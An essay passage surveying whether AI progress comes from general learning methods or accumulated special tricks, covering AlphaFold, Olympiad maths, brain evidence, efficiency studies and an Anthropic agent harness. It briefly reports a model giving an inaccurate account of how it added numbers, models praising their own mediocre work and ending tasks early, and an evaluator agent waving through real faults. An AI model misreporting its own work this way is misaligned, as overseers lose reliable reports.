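General language models came next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not built specifically for translation, was among the winners in nine of eleven language pairs at the main annual translation competition in 2024. The organisers subtitled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". Human translations remained useful throughout, both as training examples and as a standard for judging the output.

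Whether a method seems "hand-built" also depends on what it is compared with. Phrase-based translation systems look heavily hand-designed next to a neural network, but when they were new, they were the general, data-driven method that had beaten rules written by linguists.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the field's main competition, CASP, in 2018. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the system used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, then an optimisation step to search for a shape that fitted those distances.

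For AlphaFold 2, which won in 2020, DeepMind trained the whole system together but also built in more knowledge of biology and geometry. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes a part of the network that compares the protein with related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded shape. The network also keeps information about every pair of amino acids and updates each pair using a third, because the distances between the three have to form a possible triangle. Another component works the same way however the protein is rotated.

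DeepMind tested these parts by retraining the network without them. Most single removals reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing the rotation-aware component alone did little harm, but accuracy fell much more when DeepMind also removed recycling, in which the network refines its own output several times. One part can make up for the loss of another, so removing them one at a time may make each look unnecessary even when the system needs at least some of them.

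DeepMind itself removed some of the earlier model's special machinery in AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. The new model relies less on related proteins and drops the rotation-aware component, but it keeps the pair information and the triangle updates. It starts from random atom positions and improves them step by step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. According to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, it predicts the shapes of DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins.

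Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Apple also tried to remove the network parts designed specifically for proteins. They built their folding model, *SimpleFold*, from standard transformer blocks, the same basic parts that language models use. Instead of designing the network to handle rotation, they rotated the training examples at random so that it would learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

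SimpleFold did well but didn't match AlphaFold 2. TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, and a perfect match scores 1. On an easier set of proteins, the largest version of SimpleFold averaged 0.837, against 0.863 for AlphaFold 2. On a harder set, from the 2020 competition, it averaged 0.720 against 0.845. Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, as Sutton would expect, but the last step, from 1.6 billion to 3 billion parameters with more than four times as much training data, raised the average on the harder set only from 0.712 to 0.720.

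SimpleFold also depends on the specialised systems it might replace. Wang and colleagues trained the largest version on about 9 million protein structures. Only about 160,000 of these came from experiments, and earlier folding models, including AlphaFold 2, predicted the rest. SimpleFold's training data therefore still contains some of what the hand-made components contributed, even though its network leaves them out.

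### Mathematics

In January 2024 DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. A language model generated extra points and lines to add to the diagram, and a program used hand-written rules of geometry to derive what followed.

That July, an improved version and AlphaProof attempted the year's Olympiad problems. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's kind of learning to proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

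A year later an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold. Both read the problems in ordinary language and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest time, without a geometry program or a translation into Lean. Google also gave its model a collection of good solutions to learn from and general hints on approaching Olympiad problems. The specialised approach still produced comparable results that year, when a Lean-based system from the startup Harmonic also solved five of the six problems.

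By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had been open for decades. In one case, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that November in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited a widely available general model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with the main ideas behind a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three researchers verified, simplified and explained the result.

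Aaronson also described AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI, both with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In December, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checks. Outsiders can't inspect the training of internal models or the software around them, so it is harder to tell how much special machinery went into their results. But the role of the proof checker seems to have changed. AlphaProof could only search for proofs inside Lean, while newer models can find an argument without Lean and then use Lean to check it.

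### How long did the specialised systems lead?

| Field | Specialised system | More general rival | Time until overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaZero, 2017 | 20 years |
| Go | AlphaGo, March 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 19 months |
| Translation | Phrase-based Google Translate, 2006 | Neural Google Translate, 2016 | 10 years |
| Translation | Neural Google Translate, 2016 | General language models, 2024 | 8 years |
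| Protein folding | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | SimpleFold, 2025 | Not overtaken after 5 years |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model, July 2025 | 12 months |

The system with more human knowledge came first in all six rows, which fits Sutton's remark that such knowledge helps in the short term. But its arrival was almost no help in predicting when a more general system would follow. Someone who knew in 1997 that Deep Blue had needed 8,000 features could not have worked out that AlphaZero was 20 years away, because the timing depended on advances in neural networks and on chips that didn't exist yet.

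The gaps look shorter in recent years partly because slower replacements haven't happened yet and so are missing from the table. A system from 2024 can appear there as overtaken only if its successor arrived within about two years. AlphaFold 2 is one of these unfinished cases, which people can easily leave out when they argue that general methods win.

Sutton's own examples have a similar problem because he chose chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers can measure progress exactly and systems have plenty of data or practice. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept outperforming other approaches but asks which problems are similar enough to these for the lesson to apply. Tax software and aircraft autopilots still run largely on hand-written rules, but few people count them as counterexamples to the bitter lesson because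 few still call them AI. Self-driving is unsettled, since some companies have replaced their driving rules with a single network but still restrict where the cars may go.

A fairer test would look at a whole field instead of its famous victories. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. But the study covers only one field, which Sutton had already used as an example.

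If general AI follows the same pattern, the first system able to do most knowledge work could be full of tricks, as Deep Blue was.

### Search and tokenisation

Some tricks outlived the systems that introduced them, and search is the clearest case. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points, to below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. The network learned from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that does search, so much of the searching was done before the game began.

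Tokenisation is a less obvious example of a trick that has lasted. A separate program divides text into tokens from a fixed list, and the language model receives these tokens instead of letters. The most common way to build the list is to start with single characters, merge the pair that most often occurs together into a new token, and repeat until the list is long enough. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch adapted this method for neural translation in 2015 to deal with rare words, and developers of language models later adopted it.

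Tokenization causes some well-known failures, such as models miscounting the letters in a word because they received it as one or two tokens. Sutton's argument suggests that a network should learn for itself how to divide text. In 2024, researchers at Meta built a model that works from raw bytes, and it matched a token-based model with 8 billion parameters. But companies still sell language models by the token in 2026. An English token covers about four characters on average, so a model that processed each character separately would need about four times as many steps for the same text.

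Search and tokenisation have both lasted, and they fit Sutton's account better than Deep Blue's rook rules do. Neither contains much knowledge of any one task. Search uses extra computation to improve play, and tokenisation lets a model process more text with the same computation.

### Do language models follow the bitter lesson?

Sutton disagrees with the many AI researchers who regard language models as the greatest success of his approach. In September 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that these models use huge amounts of computation but also build in large amounts of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. That knowledge makes them better, which feels like progress, just as adding hand-written rules once did. He expects them to run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. In his view, a model that imitates people learns what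 a person would say, but has no goal of its own and no way to find out from the world whether it was right.

Patel, who conducted the interview, published a reply the following week. He pointed out that the original AlphaGo became superhuman after starting from human games, even though AlphaGo Zero later did better without them. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but may have been a necessary step towards something better. A model that has learned from text can then improve through reinforcement learning, as the Olympiad models did.

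In a February 2026 essay, the economics website Econlib argued that people now put their insight into shaping and steering systems that learn, instead of writing the intelligence in directly. One reader, Brent Buckner, replied that this doesn't contradict Sutton, who never objected to people designing better learning methods.

The Go ratings support Patel's reply, since AlphaGo Master reached most of AlphaGo Zero's strength while still using human data. Sutton may still be right about the long run, because the program without human data won in the end. But most jobs lack the unlimited, reliably scored practice that let AlphaGo Zero discard human games, so human data may remain necessary for them for much longer. Mathematics is closer to Go, because a proof checker can check any number of attempts. Even so, AlphaProof began with a network trained on human-written code and mathematics.

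## Does intelligence come from a few general ideas or from many special ones?

In chess, Go and translation, learned systems eventually replaced rules written by people. But even a system that learns everything for itself may end up with thousands of narrow habits instead of one ability to reason. If intelligence depends on a few ideas, a long list of fixes suggests that researchers are still missing one, but if it consists of many special parts, we should expect progress to produce such a list.

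### A mathematical limit on simple predictors

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short program could learn to predict almost any pattern. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was looking for a computable counterpart to a method of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. It takes only a few lines to describe and learns any pattern that a computer can generate. But no computer can carry it out, because there is no general way to tell which programs will go on producing output.

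He measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. The sequence 010101… has low complexity, since a short program can produce it. The digits of pi also have low complexity, although they look random. A sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program for it has to contain the results of the flips.

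A predictor is a program that reads the first symbols of a sequence and outputs a guess at the next one. It has learned the sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes and is right from then on. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He proved that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, then *p* itself has a complexity of more than *n* − *c* bits, where *c* is a constant that depends on neither *p* nor *n*. The proof is short:

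1. Take any predictor *p*. Build a sequence of zeros and ones by running *p* on the symbols so far and writing down the opposite of its guess.
2. *p* is wrong about every symbol of this sequence, so it never learns it.
3. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions that flip the output. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most that of *p* plus *c*.
4. If *p* learns everything up to *n* bits, the sequence it fails on must have a complexity above *n*. The complexity of *p* must then be above *n* − *c*.

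Guessing at random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol that the predictor rates as less likely. The limit is nearly exact, since Legg describes a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits that does learn all these sequences. He also proved that beyond a complexity of about 1,000 bits, mathematicians can no longer prove that any particular program has this power. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

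Taken alone, the theorem favours the view that intelligence is made of many special parts. A program that can learn every complex pattern has to be long, and there is no reason to think it would reduce to a few principles. But the sequences that defeat short predictors are strange. In the same paper, Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After *n* symbols, this predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for a limited time, discards those that don't match the data and uses the first one left to predict the next symbol. It starts with no knowledge of the sequence, but after a million symbols it is running programs up to a million bits long, so it can get all the complexity it needs from the data.

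The sequences that a short learning program can't learn take so much computation to produce that nobody would meet them in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short program that becomes complex through experience. Language models are a familiar example, because the code that trains them is tiny compared with the billions of weights it produces.

But Legg's short predictor is far too slow to be practical. After 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for that many steps each. A learner that has to work within hours on an ordinary amount of data must avoid most of that search, and built-in knowledge is one way to do so. The theorem doesn't show how much built-in knowledge such a learner needs, which is the practical question. Legg suggested that later work should consider how quickly a predictor learns, which is close to how Chollet later defined intelligence.

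### What the genome and the cortex suggest

The human brain is the only general learner available to study, and the size of the genome limits how much evolution can have built into the brain. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to 775 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would take up around 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Genes can instead contain rules for growing a brain, and experience must supply much of the rest.

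The genome's 775 megabytes is a lot of space, though people who expect intelligence to have a simple core often cite these figures. At 40 characters a line, it would hold about 38 programs the size of Claude Code, which has 512,000 lines. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, but even if only a tenth of it does anything useful, and much of that tenth builds the heart and the liver, it could still hold thousands of special mechanisms for the brain.

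The structure of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is better evidence for a simple core. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that the cortex looks much the same throughout, whether an area handles vision, touch or language. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the hypothesis that the brain runs one general learning algorithm back to this finding. It contrasts this hypothesis with the older view that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and that learning mostly adjusts them.

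Experiments on ferrets support the idea of a general learner. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals reacted to lights as if they could see them. These cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex, which suggests that the two areas are similar but not identical. Most of the human brain's neurons are outside the cortex, with about 69 billion of the 86 billion in the cerebellum, whose circuits look quite different. Many small, older structures control functions such as hunger, sleep and fear.

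Steven Byrnes, the AI researcher whose argument about skilled immigrants Patel borrowed, bases a forecast on the idea that intelligence has a simple core. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario that was common among AI theorists in the 2000s, in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. He thinks something like it could still happen, though not with language models. In his view, the cortex and some related structures run a learning algorithm that researchers haven't yet discovered and that is fairly simple compared with what people learn by using it. People invented farming, writing and science without anyone to copy, so a system with the same algorithm wouldn't need the expert-written examples that AI companies buy.

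Byrnes thinks only part of the brain is simple. In his view, the older structures contain many special circuits that supply drives such as hunger and curiosity, so the simple core explains how people learn but not where their goals come from. If he is right, fixing language models case by case is a poor guide to when general AI will arrive, because the decisive step is discovering the core's learning algorithm, and most of those fixes don't bring that discovery closer. The obvious weakness of this view is that nobody has found the algorithm. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, and the scale of the cortex may matter as much as its design.

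Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought intelligence had no core principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large number of simple agents, none of which is intelligent. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder activates one called Add, which activates others to find a block, pick it up and put it on the tower. Minsky wrote that "the trick" that makes people intelligent "is that there is no trick", and that the power of the mind comes from its diversity.

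Minsky also had an answer to the coordinator problem, the weak point of general AI built as a network of specialised agents. He thought that children develop less by adding skills than by adding new ways to manage the skills they have. For example, a child who judges an amount of water by the height of the glass can keep that rule and learn when another should overrule it. On this view, the managers are specialised agents too, and no single agent needs to understand everything. But Minsky offered his book as a set of suggestions and reported almost no experiments that could have shown him wrong.

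The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used biology to strengthen the case for many parts. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he pointed out that animals can do many things too early in life to have learned them. Spiders hunt soon after they hatch, a foal walks within hours, and a squirrel a few months old can jump from tree to tree. An animal that had to learn such things by trial and error would die before it mastered them. Zador argued that most of these abilities come from evolution, and that the genome passes them on in compressed form, as rules for wiring the brain.

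A child seems to learn from far less data than a language model, but by his argument the child starts with a brain that evolution adapted to the world over a very long time. Training a model has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. The missing ability that Patel and Sutskever describe may therefore depend more on a good starting structure than on a better learning algorithm. Researchers could supply that structure by hand, but they could also let training find it, as evolution did without a designer.

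Zador's examples are mostly movements and instincts, which animals have needed for millions of years. But people can also learn tax law and Python, which their genes contain nothing about. This is the best evidence that some of what evolution built is general, even if many special mechanisms support it.

### How a language model adds two numbers

Researchers can inspect an artificial network more closely than a brain. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of language models that do simple sums. They wanted to know whether the models had learned a proper method, such as adding digit by digit and carrying, or had memorised answers from their training text.

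Nikankin and colleagues found something in between. A fairly small number of neurons did most of the arithmetic, and each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron in their catalogue raises the scores of answers such as 5, 05 and 005. For 47 + 28, one neuron might raise the scores of all results between 70 and 80, and another those of all results that end in 5. No single neuron computes the sum, but both of these raise the score of 75. The researchers called this a bag of heuristics, meaning an unordered collection of rules of thumb, and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

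Later work found more order in the models' arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied models of similar size, including two of the same ones. They reported that the models represent numbers as positions on circles and add them by adding angles. On a circle where ten steps make a full turn, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Other circles have a different number of steps and supply other information about the result. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 fits both this account and the earlier one. The rules that seem like a loose collection when researchers sort neurons one by one may be part of a more regular method that appears when they study how the model represents numbers.

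Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. This explanation didn't match the method it had used, so a model's own account is poor evidence of whether it works by general rules or by special ones.

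All these experiments used short sums, and other abilities may work differently. But they show that a network can consist of many small tricks that aren't engineering tricks, because no engineer designed them or spent time on them. A single training procedure produced them, along with the model's grammar and its knowledge of geography. Minsky and Sutton could therefore both be right, Minsky about what is inside a finished system and Sutton about how to build it.

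This evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that people will have to assemble general AI piece by piece. But learned heuristics can be brittle, just like hand-written ones. Patterns that work for three-digit numbers may fail on twelve-digit numbers, and developers then add a trick of their own by giving the model a calculator or letting it run code.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

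Brains and networks show what an intelligent system may consist of. How researchers get to one is a separate question, which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, nine years before they argued about AlphaGo Zero.

Hanson thinks past innovation has mostly been an accumulation of small gains, and he saw no reason for AI to be an exception. As evidence he pointed to citations, which roughly measure a paper's importance. Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano found in 2008 that citations follow nearly the same distribution in every field they studied, once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. If progress depended on a few big ideas much more in one science than in another, the distributions should differ.

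The common curve is close to a lognormal distribution with a variance of 1.3 on the log scale. By that formula, the top 10% of papers receive about 44% of all citations, but the top 1% receive only about 12%. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, though, because they reflect what researchers found worth mentioning, which isn't the same as what made systems better, and people stop citing an idea once it is in every textbook.

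Measurements of software performance also gave Hanson some support. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that compared progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem solver. Improvements tended to be small and fairly smooth over the years. Better algorithms contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, since people notice and measure the areas that are doing well.

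Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that a few insights could produce an enormous jump in AI's ability. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, and evolution is too slow to have made many major inventions in the brain since then. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky concluded that a few changes, perhaps including more of the same tissue, had produced the enormous jump in human ability. Hanson replied that the jump came largely from culture. Once people could talk, they kept each other's discoveries, and thousands of generations of small additions led to spacecraft.

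It's hard to say who predicted better. The blogger 1a3orn reviewed the whole debate in 2023 and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better, though one could defend anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky has said that events went even further in his direction than he had expected.

The evidence since 2008 mostly favours Yudkowsky on method. Hanson spoke warmly that year of Cyc, a project begun in 1984 in which people entered millions of statements of common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models acquired far more of this knowledge from text, with one kind of network. Hanson's expectations about pace have been closer to events. No small team suddenly built a superintelligence. Models improved over many years, at great expense, and the leading companies stayed close to each other. Both men had treated method and pace as linked, but a general method can take over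 and still need a long series of improvements, as language models did.

### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Economists of AI have since tried to measure those improvements directly, usually by asking how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same result as an old one. A method that needs a tenth as much is a tenfold gain in efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from published results that the gains between 2012 and 2023 multiplied to about 22,000-fold, an average of 2.8-fold a year.

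A figure of this size seems to require many discoveries. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether it does by training small models. They replaced the newer components of a modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than half. Their effects also overlapped. Starting from the kind of network that was standard before 2017, the separate gains from all the changes they tested multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes combined gave a gain of only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

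They traced the missing factor to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. One is the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece after another, to the transformer. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

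The other change corrected a mistake in a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, which had advised developers to use most of any extra computing for larger models. In 2022 DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size.

| Change | Estimated gain by 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
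| Balancing model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply to roughly 3,360, so the shares are of that number's logarithm. By this count, two large changes explain 88% of the progress, and the many small tricks explain the rest. Ho and colleagues also found a hint of this in their 2024 study. When they let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, they found a marked difference only for 2017, when the transformer appeared, though they had too little data to be confident.

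Gundlach and colleagues also showed that a single idea can look like steady progress for years. Suppose developers discover nothing new and only train larger transformers of one modern type. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with size, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, whatever their size. Smooth curves are therefore weaker evidence for Hanson than they seem, because they may come from either many small ideas or one large idea and a growing budget.

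The experiments have weaknesses. The largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a commercial one. Anson Ho objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the conclusions depend on extending the trend across about five orders of magnitude. A slightly better-tuned LSTM could change the result considerably. It is also debatable whether the transformer is one idea, since its designers combined several ideas already in use.

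Efficiency may be the wrong measure for small tricks, too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest that many changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. As models grow, calculations become unstable and memory runs out, and a run that fails halfway produces nothing. Gundlach and colleagues agree that some of the components they tested do little for efficiency but make training more reliable. As with the parts of AlphaFold 2, developers may have needed a fix even if its measured gain was small.

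### Better data

Neither of the two large changes involves the training text. Patel and Han took model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on every combination of the two. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so a newer design helped even with older text.

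Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reached a similar result in a different way. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, while training the original cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 8 for better data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for running the calculations more efficiently on the chips. These factors are guesses, and he says he has never trained a language model. He thinks the learning algorithm itself has improved by less than a factor of ten since the transformer. He takes this as mild support for the view that researchers soon get close to the best an approach allows, and that the next large gain needs a different approach.

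Better data can come from a few general ideas or from many special ones, depending on how people improve it. The text in the newest collection that Patel and Han used was selected by a program trained to predict which pages make models better. This general method replaced cruder rules, such as taking pages that Reddit users had recommended. The tasks and answers that companies buy from doctors and lawyers, however, are many special contributions. Patel and Han didn't include these, so their factor of 12 mainly measures improvement from general methods. The factor may also be smaller for large models, which are harmed less by mediocre training text.

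Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that people credit algorithms with much of the progress that came from data. He thought even reinforcement learning succeeded partly because of data, since models had first become good enough to solve some tasks by chance and so had successful attempts to learn from. But he also saw signs that real changes to algorithms were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

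### How fast algorithms improve now

Estimates of how fast efficiency is currently improving differ widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare systems that had never taken the same test. They estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
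|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Small models, published designs and public text, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Model designs and scaling, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8× | Published language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6× | Results on many benchmarks |
| Anson Ho's best guess | About 10× | All training, including reinforcement learning |

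The estimates differ partly because they include different things, but much of the spread comes from uncertainty. Anson Ho gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His own guess is tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after GPT-2, should have been a million times as efficient, which he finds hard to believe because the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that better data and the growing advantage of a few old ideas account for most of the gap.

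Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has access to figures that outsiders lack. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available when released, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

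AI companies' own figures may avoid one of the problems that Gundlach and colleagues found. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that these companies compare their methods every few months, at similar budgets. If so, their figures would include little of the growing advantage of an old idea such as the transformer, and most of the progress they record would be new.

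Kaplan's finding suggests that better methods mattered more than bigger machines, but it doesn't tell us how many methods there were. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning is one general idea, but developers apply it through thousands of separately built training environments, so whether the gain came from one large advance or many small ones depends on whether we count the ideas or the work of applying them.

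The latest data may show another lump. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A major new idea could cause this acceleration, but so could better data or much larger training runs. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of the models' capabilities didn't accelerate as much, and researchers don't yet agree on why.

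## Do newer models need fewer tricks?

If models are improving this fast, they should stop needing some of the fixes built around them. Developers can test this by removing a fix and giving a newer model similar work.

### Anthropic's harness for building applications

An engineer at Anthropic did this while trying to get Claude to build complete applications without human help. Anthropic's 2026 account starts with two weaknesses in the models. On long jobs, they lost coherence as the context window filled, and some also showed "context anxiety", wrapping up early because they were apparently close to the limit. Models also confidently praised their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

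The usual remedy for a full window is compaction, in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and the same agent carries on. This wasn't enough to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, so the engineer and colleagues used context resets, in which they cleared the window and started a new agent with written notes on the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem but made the harness more complicated and each run slower and more expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely finished early, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one long session with compaction.

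The next version of the harness had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The engineer told the planner to avoid technical detail, since a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. A generator wrote the program in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agreed on what would count as finished, which in one project took 27 criteria for a single sprint. The evaluator opened the running application, clicked through it as a user would, and graded it. If any grade fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

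To test the harness, the engineer asked both it and a single agent, each using Opus 4.5, to build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's tool looked reasonable at first, but its games didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. Its planner specified 16 features over ten sprints. The engineer could play the resulting game, although the character sank into a platform and one wall was too high to jump over.

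The evaluator itself needed a lot of fixing. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work, much as the supervisor in Anthropic's office shop kept granting lenient treatment. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for poor judgements and rewrote its instructions. This was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness, reasoning that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Such assumptions may be wrong from the start, and they go out of date as models improve. The engineer first cut the harness back drastically while also trying new ideas, but could not match the original results or tell which of the removed parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one component at a time.

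Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work. The new model could keep a long job coherent, so the engineer removed the sprints but kept the planner, because without it the generator began building at once and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator now ran only at the end of a build. It was an unnecessary expense for many jobs that had been at the edge of Opus 4.5's ability, because Opus 4.6 could do them alone, but it still caught serious faults on harder jobs.

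One of the harder jobs, a program for composing and recording music in a browser, took about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The engineer had also added a new trick, instructions for building an AI agent into the application, because Claude's training data contained little on such a recent subject.

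The engineer concluded that the range of interesting harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves". It moved partly because the engineer kept choosing harder jobs. For a job of fixed difficulty, each new model needed fewer parts. The work people do now is a fairly fixed target for general AI, so models that need fewer fixes each year to do the same work are getting closer to that target.

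This evidence comes from one engineer, who did a small number of runs and judged them mainly by using the applications. Anthropic doesn't report scores with and without each part. The game maker and the music program are different jobs, so comparing their costs doesn't show how much the simplification saved.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

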